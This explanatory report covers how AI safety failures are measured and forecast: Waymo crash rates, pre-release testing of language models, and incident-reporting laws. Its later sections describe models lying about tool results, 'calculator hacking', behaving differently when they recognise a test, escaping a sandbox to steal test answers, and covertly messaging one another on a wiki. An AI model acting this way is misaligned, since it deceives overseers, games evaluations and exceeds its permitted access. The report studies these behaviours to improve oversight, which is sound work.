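| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's advantage was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. Those 88 were nearly half of its 183 injury crashes. A careful car can probably do little to avoid being hit from behind.

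Most of the work in a comparison like this goes into estimating the human crash rate. Waymo starts with police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then makes three adjustments.

The first adjustment is for location. Human drivers in San Francisco have a serious-injury rate about four times that of drivers in Phoenix, and rates also vary within a city. Waymo therefore weights each area's human crash rate by the share of its own miles driven there.

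The second adjustment is for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this step, Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the other two rows, which probably makes the human rates there too low.

The third concerns the unit. When two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the human total, but when a Waymo car collides with a human-driven car, only the Waymo car's miles are in Waymo's total. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile instead of crashes per mile. Nationally, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022 but only 1.9 crashes, so comparing Waymo's rate with the second figure would make self-driving cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

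Waymo acknowledges the comparison is still imperfect. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but the human mileage data don't record the time of day. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for judging how Waymo's cars affect road safety now, but a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, as well as incidents that were not real crashes. Of the remaining 736 crashes, from all companies, they kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was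 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they cover different kinds of crash and different years, but the gap suggests the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the method.

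IIHS mainly criticized the data. It could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any company other than Waymo, because only Waymo had published its driverless miles. IIHS president David Harkey said that the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" if driverless cars spread widely. Anyone can check Waymo's crash list against the federal reports, but researchers have to trust its mileage figures.

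### Did disengagements predict crashes?

California's self-driving car program could have been the best test of a leading indicator for AI. In September 2014 the state began letting companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a driver ready to take over. Companies had to report every collision and every disengagement, meaning each time a car had to leave autonomous mode during a test (*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, 2021). The state published both sets of reports every year.

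Disengagements look like a promising indicator because they are much more common than crashes, and in some of them a human prevented a crash. Researchers often use them in place of crashes, partly because it can be hard to tell who caused a collision, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (2021).

The obvious way to test whether disengagements predict crashes is to check whether companies with more disengagements per mile in one year had more crashes per mile in the next. Published studies that do this are hard to find. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) reports 128 crashes in California between 2014 and 2018, but it relates disengagements to miles driven and crashes to the number of cars tested, so it doesn't show whether disengagements predict crashes. There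 may also be too little data for the test. By July 2020, 62 companies had permits, but the reliability study used only four (Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox) because they had tested extensively. A few years of data from four companies might give twenty comparisons.

The measure would be doubtful even with a large dataset, partly because it mixes different kinds of events. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) distinguishes disengagements started by the car, started by the driver and planned by the company, but before 2018 some companies did not clearly report which was which. The state also set no categories for causes, so each group of researchers made up its own.

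The disengagement rate also depends on the driver. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that disengagements may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed. A company trying out a new component will probably record more disengagements than one testing a finished system. Driver intervention also obscures the link with crashes, since a company with cautious test drivers could have more disengagements but fewer crashes than one with inattentive drivers.

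The choice of test roads can affect the figures even more. Suppose two companies have equally good cars, which disengage once every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 2,000 miles downtown. The first company does 90% of its testing in the suburbs and the second does 90% downtown. Over 100,000 miles, the first will record about 10 disengagements and the second about 46, so the second company's car will look much worse in the published figures.

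California has now dropped the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because companies had to report even routine and precautionary disengagements. Under the new rules, a company testing with a driver reports a takeover only if a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably, a narrower measure that stakeholders had lobbied for. It should contain less noise, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. If a driver takes over because the car misjudged a cyclist, and nothing has broken, one company might call that a system failure and another might not.

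Disengagements would have become less useful anyway, since a car with no driver cannot hand over to one. The car's sensors can still record hard braking, whether or not anyone is inside. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies applying for a commercial permit to submit their miles, collisions and braking events for the same fleet. After a few years, researchers with those records could test whether braking events rise before crashes do.

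### How many miles are enough

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet may have none for a long time. If the true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths are independent, the chance of no deaths in N miles is

e^(−r × N)

A fleet with a death rate of r per mile has about a 5% chance of driving N miles without a death when r × N is 3. If a fleet has driven N miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below 3/N per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

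The United States has about 1.2 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/N equal to that rate gives N = 250 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about that far without a death to show that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo passed that distance in the second quarter of 2026. It had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), and has been adding about 50 million a quarter. But the rule works only if nobody has died, and Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries, with three such crashes in total. Each fatal crash would raise the distance needed:

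| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 645 million |

At its current pace, Waymo would reach 395 million miles in early 2027 and 645 million in 2028.

The national death rate is only a rough standard because it includes freeways and rural roads. The calculation also treats all the miles as driven by one unchanging system. If Waymo had changed its software so much that only the latest 50 million miles were relevant, a record of no deaths in those miles would show only that the rate was below 6 per 100 million, which is five times the national rate.

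Serious-injury rates can be estimated much sooner than death rates because serious injuries are more common. With three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, Waymo's true rate is very unlikely to be more than about a seventh of the human rate. It is reasonable to assume, though not certain, that deaths fall by as much. The assumption would be weaker for a flawed software update that affected the whole fleet on one day, since it could cause many deaths without any earlier rise in injuries.

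The same arithmetic explains why testing before launch can't show whether a car is safer than a human driver. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. A company that finished a stage without an injury crash would have shown only that its injury crash rate was below 60 per million miles, which is 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The state therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe.

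### Press reports against official reports

California requires companies to report collisions, so researchers can also check how much an incident database built from news stories misses. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the state's reports. The database had 75 incidents, from 565 news reports, between July 2014 and February 2025. From 2019 onwards, it recorded zero to four a month, while the state recorded up to 22.

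The two monthly series were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to only 0.20, which was not statistically significant. When Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each month from each source, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. A search for sudden changes found five in the official reports and three in the database, and only two coincided. The database did not show the mid-2023 change that they link to Cruise suspending its service. Its entries did rise sharply after famous crashes, such as the one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

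Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by miles driven and found that the rate fell between December 2020 and November 2024. They concluded that growth in use, rather than growing risk, explained the number of incidents. The evidence is weak because a fall that large could easily have occurred by chance (p = 0.27). Their mileage data came from California's testing programme, so it probably left out many of the miles that Waymo's cars drove with paying passengers.

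Abraham and colleagues then read the incidents as an expert would. They set aside Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising the car, and looked for signs that a company had expanded. They identified Waymo's first recorded crash in California in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022, and the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's withdrawal. They take this as evidence that informed people can draw sound conclusions from incident data. But they knew the industry's history beforehand and assumed that companies seldom make their cars less safe. A regulator monitoring these cars would need to check that assumption.

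### What general-purpose models lack

A mile is an imperfect unit of use, as the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco shows, but a chatbot conversation is a far worse one. One conversation may be about a recipe and the next about suicide, and an AI agent might work for a minute or a week on a single request. Chatbots also have no equivalent of the human crash rate. Nobody knows how often people come to harm after taking advice from a friend or a search engine, so even a perfectly measured chatbot rate would have little to be compared with.

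Harm from a crash is also easy to notice. A self-driving car's sensors record the impact, and the other driver, the police and an insurer may all have their own accounts. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may get worse weeks later without connecting it to the advice, and the company sees only the conversation. If the person used a model that anyone can download, its developer may not see the conversation either.

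Data on Level 2 cars is less complete than data on self-driving cars. Owners drive Level 2 cars themselves, and the manufacturer may learn of a crash only through a complaint or a lawsuit. NHTSA expects companies to correct or add to 9% of their Level 2 reports, compared with 4% of the urgent reports on self-driving cars, which tend to have more sensors and better recording equipment. Regulators can count Level 2 crashes but have no routine record of the miles these cars drive, although each car has an odometer.

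## Do tests before release predict failures in use?

Chatbots have no measure of use as good as the mile is for driving, but a developer can give a model hundreds of thousands of prompts before release and count the bad answers. These test results are the AI counterpart of a bank's key risk indicators (KRIs). Their predictions should be easier to check than those of KRIs, because a bank may wait years for enough losses to test a KRI, while a popular model receives more prompts in a day than its testers could write. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have each published comparisons of forecasts from small tests with results at a larger scale.

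### From a thousand prompts to a million

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a test set usually has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send models billions a day. By the rule of three, a model that answers 1,000 test prompts safely could still fail on up to three in every 1,000, or three million in a billion.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that gets a refusal 9,999 times may get a dangerous answer on the next try. They call the chance of a bad answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and they forecast the highest one as follows:

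1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of, say, 1,000 prompts. The tester can ask many times and count, or read off the probability that the model assigns to one particular bad answer.
2. Keep the ten highest values and turn each into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest prompt and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
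4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.
5. Turn the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of only three curves, whatever distribution the draws come from. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel curve, for which the logarithm of the share above a given level falls in a straight line as the level rises. The Pareto tails used for bank losses lead to a different curve. Their argument for the Gumbel curve is partly an analogy with how models improve during training, so the better reason to accept it is that the forecasts work.

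In terms of probabilities, the line means that

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt expected among n prompts, and C and k come from the fit. If the probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a chance of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the next values are about 10⁻²·⁷ and 10⁻¹·⁸. The last column below shows what happens if the riskiest of the 1,000 test prompts is somewhat safer.

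| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest one | The same, with a safer riskiest test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 340 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 | 1 in 79 |

In this example, the model would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 prompts, each asked once, but a single user among a million could exploit its weak spot within a few dozen tries. The forecast also depends on very few prompts, as a bank's tail estimate depends on a few large losses. The real method fits ten points instead of two, which makes the forecast somewhat more stable.

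To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, and 72% were within a factor of ten. A lognormal curve fitted to all the test prompts, not just the riskiest ten, was off by a factor of about 250. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake before a release, and the lognormal forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

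An error of a factor of 50 is less serious than it sounds, because most of these probabilities were minute, each being the chance of one exact sentence. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each question at least 100 times and counted any answer containing the key fact. The error there was a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast what share of prompts would usually produce the key fact when no test prompt had done so. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the lognormal curve was off by a factor of thousands.

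The larger "deployment" in these experiments was more prompts from the same source, at most 1,000 times as many as in the test. The experiments show that the line can be extended to a larger number of similar prompts. They do not compare a forecast with a real release, where people ask different questions and attackers change their prompts when one fails. When Jones and colleagues used the method to choose between two attacking models, its forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extended the line.

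### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has compared test results from before release with the model's behaviour in real use. Its researchers described "production evaluations" in December 2025, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reported a much fuller test. Before a release, the researchers cut off a real ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking checks the reply for twenty kinds of bad behaviour, from harassment to lying about what a tool returned. After the release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed, from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data.

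The typical forecast was quite close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were about ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
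| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation implied that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

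Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a simple rule, that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Over all twenty behaviours, the simulation did no better than this rule (p = 0.66). It was closer for 11 of the 20, but its errors on made-up facts and calculator hacking offset that advantage. Past losses are also a strong predictor of future losses at banks, so the rule is harder to beat than it looks.

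OpenAI puts more emphasis on the behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation beat the simple rule of assuming no change in 8 cases out of 11. That comparison favours the simulation, because the simple rule is bound to be wrong about large changes, and nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change that much. Someone deciding on a release would want to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. By the published figures, the simulation forecast a rate that differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and five of them then moved in the forecast direction.

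The method looks better at comparing models when both are simulated, since errors that affect both simulations cancel out. Using it on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5 times. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, got seven right. Those prompts were never meant to measure frequency. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report published with that model, that error rates on them do not represent average use.

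The final forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made after its release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore could not adjust the forecasts to fit the outcomes, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March version. The grader is another weak point. If it overlooks a kind of lie in the simulation, it will probably overlook the same kind in real use, so the two rates could agree even though both are too low.

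### Models that recognise a test

Tests predict failures poorly if the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real conversations, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. The tests will then show one failure per 100,000 conversations, and the forecast will be too low by a factor of 100. Bank staff can also behave differently when a manager watches an indicator, but they seldom know which transactions the manager will examine.

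Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. They also searched the model's written reasoning to see how often it considered whether it was being tested without being asked. It reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 27% of samples from tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in the replayed conversations.

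OpenAI has reported that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Replaying real conversations seems to remove most of this problem for ordinary chats. It helps less with rare and dangerous situations, which hardly ever appear in past conversations, so testers have to invent them. Searches of models' written reasoning will also miss a model that recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

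### New tools, new uses and users who adapt

Most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues found this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after release, so that only the technical setting differed from real use. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They attribute the differences to a separate system that generated the replies, and they have since replaced it.

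Tools that act on the outside world are harder to simulate. An AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read and change files, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools. For 120,000 coding tasks by its own employees, the researchers gave the simulator the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to networks. A separate model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the additions, about the same as guessing.

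OpenAI now uses such simulations in its release decisions. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's Sol model. However, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

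Even a perfect simulation would only replay last month's conversations. If a company lets its model make purchases for the first time, those conversations contain no purchases, so the simulation will not forecast any wrong purchases. Users also change what they ask as they learn what a new model can do. The simulation covers only one reply, so it cannot show how a user would react to it. Even with the same model, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week than between one release and the next. Some of the weekly variation came from changes OpenAI made to the product.

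Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested forecasts based on old conversations by replaying about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five newer OpenAI models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. That is surprisingly good for such old data, and it would let outsiders run a rough check without a company's private records. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work was done. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without agents.

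### What an average score hides

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The study also grouped the questions into families of four close variants, and counted a family as passed only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%, and the least consistent model scored about 19%, although it could solve nearly every family at least once.

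The questions overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are also less informative about text. The gap between the two scores still matters for forecasting, because an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete twenty steps in a row 54% of the time.

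An average score also doesn't show how failures are spread across questions. A model that fails on 3% of tries at every question and a model that always fails on the same 3% of questions both score 97%. The second model's developer can find those questions and block them or warn users, while the first model's failures can occur on any question and often won't recur when somebody tries to reproduce them. Testers can distinguish the two only by asking the same question many times, as Jones and colleagues did.

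### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run on their most capable models and how they will respond to the results. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, proposes building these frameworks around KRIs, as other industries do. A developer, or preferably a regulator, would first decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer would then set thresholds for KRIs, mainly the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and pair each with a threshold for a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the model crossed a KRI threshold and the safeguards did not meet the paired threshold, development would stop until they did.

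Their made-up example uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60%, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance that it causes $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer tolerated less risk, it would need better security at the same score or would have to apply the same security at a lower score.

Campos and colleagues admit that linking a test score to a level of risk in this way is still difficult, and their example gives no reason for setting the threshold at 60% rather than 40% or 80%. They suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to master to make a particular attack more likely, but this has the same problems as expert scenarios. Existing frameworks are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 22% for its KRIs. The company had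 named the biology benchmarks it would use, but not the accuracy that would cause concern.

These KRIs measure what a model could help someone do, such as hacking, whereas the rates that OpenAI forecast measure how often a model does something wrong, such as lying about tools. OpenAI has checked several of those rates against later behaviour, but it counted bad replies without tracing whether they harmed anyone. No one appears to have published a test of a capability threshold against later incidents.

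Such a test would be slow for the most serious risks, as it is for expert forecasts of epidemics, but a developer could learn sooner from less serious incidents. Campos and colleagues suggest counting real incidents in the logs of a released model and setting a threshold that would trigger new safeguards if the earlier estimates proved too optimistic. Those counts would supply the missing comparison between test scores and harm, at least for kinds of misuse that show up in the logs.

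### From frequent failures to rare disasters

OpenAI's results support rough forecasts of failures that happen at least a few times in every 100,000 replies. Jones and colleagues' results support extending a forecast to perhaps 1,000 times as many prompts, though errors of a factor of ten or more are quite common. There is no track record for forecasts of anything rarer.

Sample size explains part of this limit. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 300,000 messages would contain 1.5 cases on average, and 22% of simulations that size would contain none. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

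Testers need fewer conversations if they know where a failure is likely to occur. Suppose a failure happens once in ten million conversations, and only in the one conversation in 1,000 that concerns medication doses. It then happens in one in 10,000 of those conversations, so testers would need 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it, instead of 30 million ordinary ones. They would divide the rate they found by 1,000 to get the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as a next step. It only helps with dangers that somebody has thought of, and calculator hacking was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues say an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before release, but it was a common failure.

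Frequent failures may help predict severe ones if both come from the same underlying weakness. Sheahan and Carroll found a hint of this when they ranked models from several companies by how often a judge model flagged problems in their replies to ordinary WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing high-stakes misbehaviour such as deception and resisting oversight. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures, in which case the rankings would agree without either measuring severe failures. They do not know which explanation is right.

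A severe incident also depends on factors outside the model, such as its permissions and monitoring. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive action once in a million tasks, has the permissions to carry it out in one case out of 100, and gets past the company's monitoring one time in ten. If these rates are independent, the harm happens once in a billion tasks. Tests of the model's replies help estimate only the first rate. The other two can change overnight when a customer grants wider access or a monitoring system goes down. The three rates may also not be independent. A model that hid its destructive actions would get past monitoring far more often than one time in ten, and its failures would be the hardest to count, both before and after release.

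## What an AI incident database would need

Tests before release can estimate how often a model misbehaves, but harm also depends on users, permissions and monitoring. To check a forecast of harm, researchers need records of what happened after release, kept to standards like those that make bank loss data usable. Several governments now require AI companies to report incidents, and these reports could be used to build such records.

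### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report any incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
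- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadline is 2 days for an infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else, as Sidhu and colleagues explain.

It is unclear when the incident reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act begins. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about its draft guidance, gave August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 then moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for many systems and to 2 August 2028 for those that existing product legislation covers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when the delay was still a provisional deal, listed incident reporting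 among the high-risk duties. The uncertainty probably has little practical effect, because the delayed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 binds hardly anyone until those rules apply.

Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these providers up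 to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025)). Four kinds of event count:

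- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

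New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The OECD's 29 criteria are a common form that governments could adopt, but filling it in is voluntary.

A case from July 2026 shows how much depends on the wording of reporting laws. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The models escaped their isolated test environment, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena think that California's law arguably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and it is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI or showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If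 We're Lucky*, conclude that the incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not on the market, and MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test.

Some of these schemes would produce much better data than others:

| Scheme | Details useful to a forecaster | Who can see the reports |
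|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Separate dates for the incident and its detection, software version | National authorities |
| EU, general-purpose models | Start, end and detection dates, likely cause | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California | One date and a short description | The state's emergency office, which may share them with other parts of government |
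| OECD criteria | Type of cause, the system's autonomy, groups harmed | Depends on who adopts them |

The EU forms would give a forecaster the most information, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different parts of the EU system and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. California's reports are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. From 1 January 2027 the state must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

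None of the schemes seems to record how much a system is used. California's list of required contents, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, includes no such measure. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European and OECD forms in some detail without mentioning one, and their own proposed form also lacks it.

### How bank and AI records compare

Self-driving cars have better records than other AI systems, because American regulators require crash reports and Waymo publishes its mileage. For most other AI, the comparison with banks looks like this:

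| Requirement | Bank records | AI records now |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reporting above a threshold | ORX members report every loss of €20,000 or more | Databases rely mostly on the press, and laws cover only severe incidents |
| A measure of use | Gross income every quarter | Rarely public |
| A rule for what counts as one event | Losses with the same underlying cause are one event | Each database has its own rule, and the laws leave the question open |
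| A severity scale | Money lost | Types of harm and numbers of people, with no common unit |
| Dates | Occurrence, discovery and accounting | Separate dates on EU forms, one date in California |
| System version | No direct equivalent, though each event has a business line | On the EU's high-risk form, but often missing from news reports |
| Near misses | Outside the loss pools | In some public databases, and in a few voluntary reports |
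| Outside checks | Supervisors' examinations and yearly independent reviews | No routine checks |
| Confidentiality | ORX removes the bank's name | Public databases name companies, and governments keep most reports private |
| Data returned to contributors | Benchmarks and event-level data | Public databases are open to everyone, but regulators have no duty to send event-level data back |

### Which failures to record

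A threshold works only if companies report everything above it and it is low enough to produce a useful number of records. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Even if companies reported every incident at that level, the database might gain one record every few years. A threshold closer to the banks' would cover, for example, any harm that needed medical treatment or cost someone more than $10,000.

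Companies also cannot report incidents they do not notice. OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. TNW reports that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. Automated monitoring misses ordinary failures too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

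The operators of a database can estimate how many incidents it misses by comparing two independent sources. Suppose companies report 40 cases of harmful medical advice and a hospital survey finds 30, with 12 cases in both. The companies reported 12 of the survey's 30 cases, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all cases, there were about 100 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. If both sources mostly contain cases that reached the news, they will overlap more than independent sources would, and the estimate will be too low.

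The German wiki also shows the need for a counting rule. Its 18,000 posts could be 18,000 incidents or one, and under ORX's common-cause rule they would probably be one. An AI database would do better to give each underlying flaw an ID number and link it to a record of each harm it caused. Analysts could then estimate separately how often flaws appear and how much damage each one does. The model's developer would have to issue the ID numbers, since a hospital whose chatbot recommends a wrong dose cannot know that forty other hospitals have had the same problem.

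Near misses are the largest untapped source of data. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. The laws mostly leave near misses out, and the main exception is SB 53's clause on deceptive models. TNW notes that the EU has no clear deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing damage.

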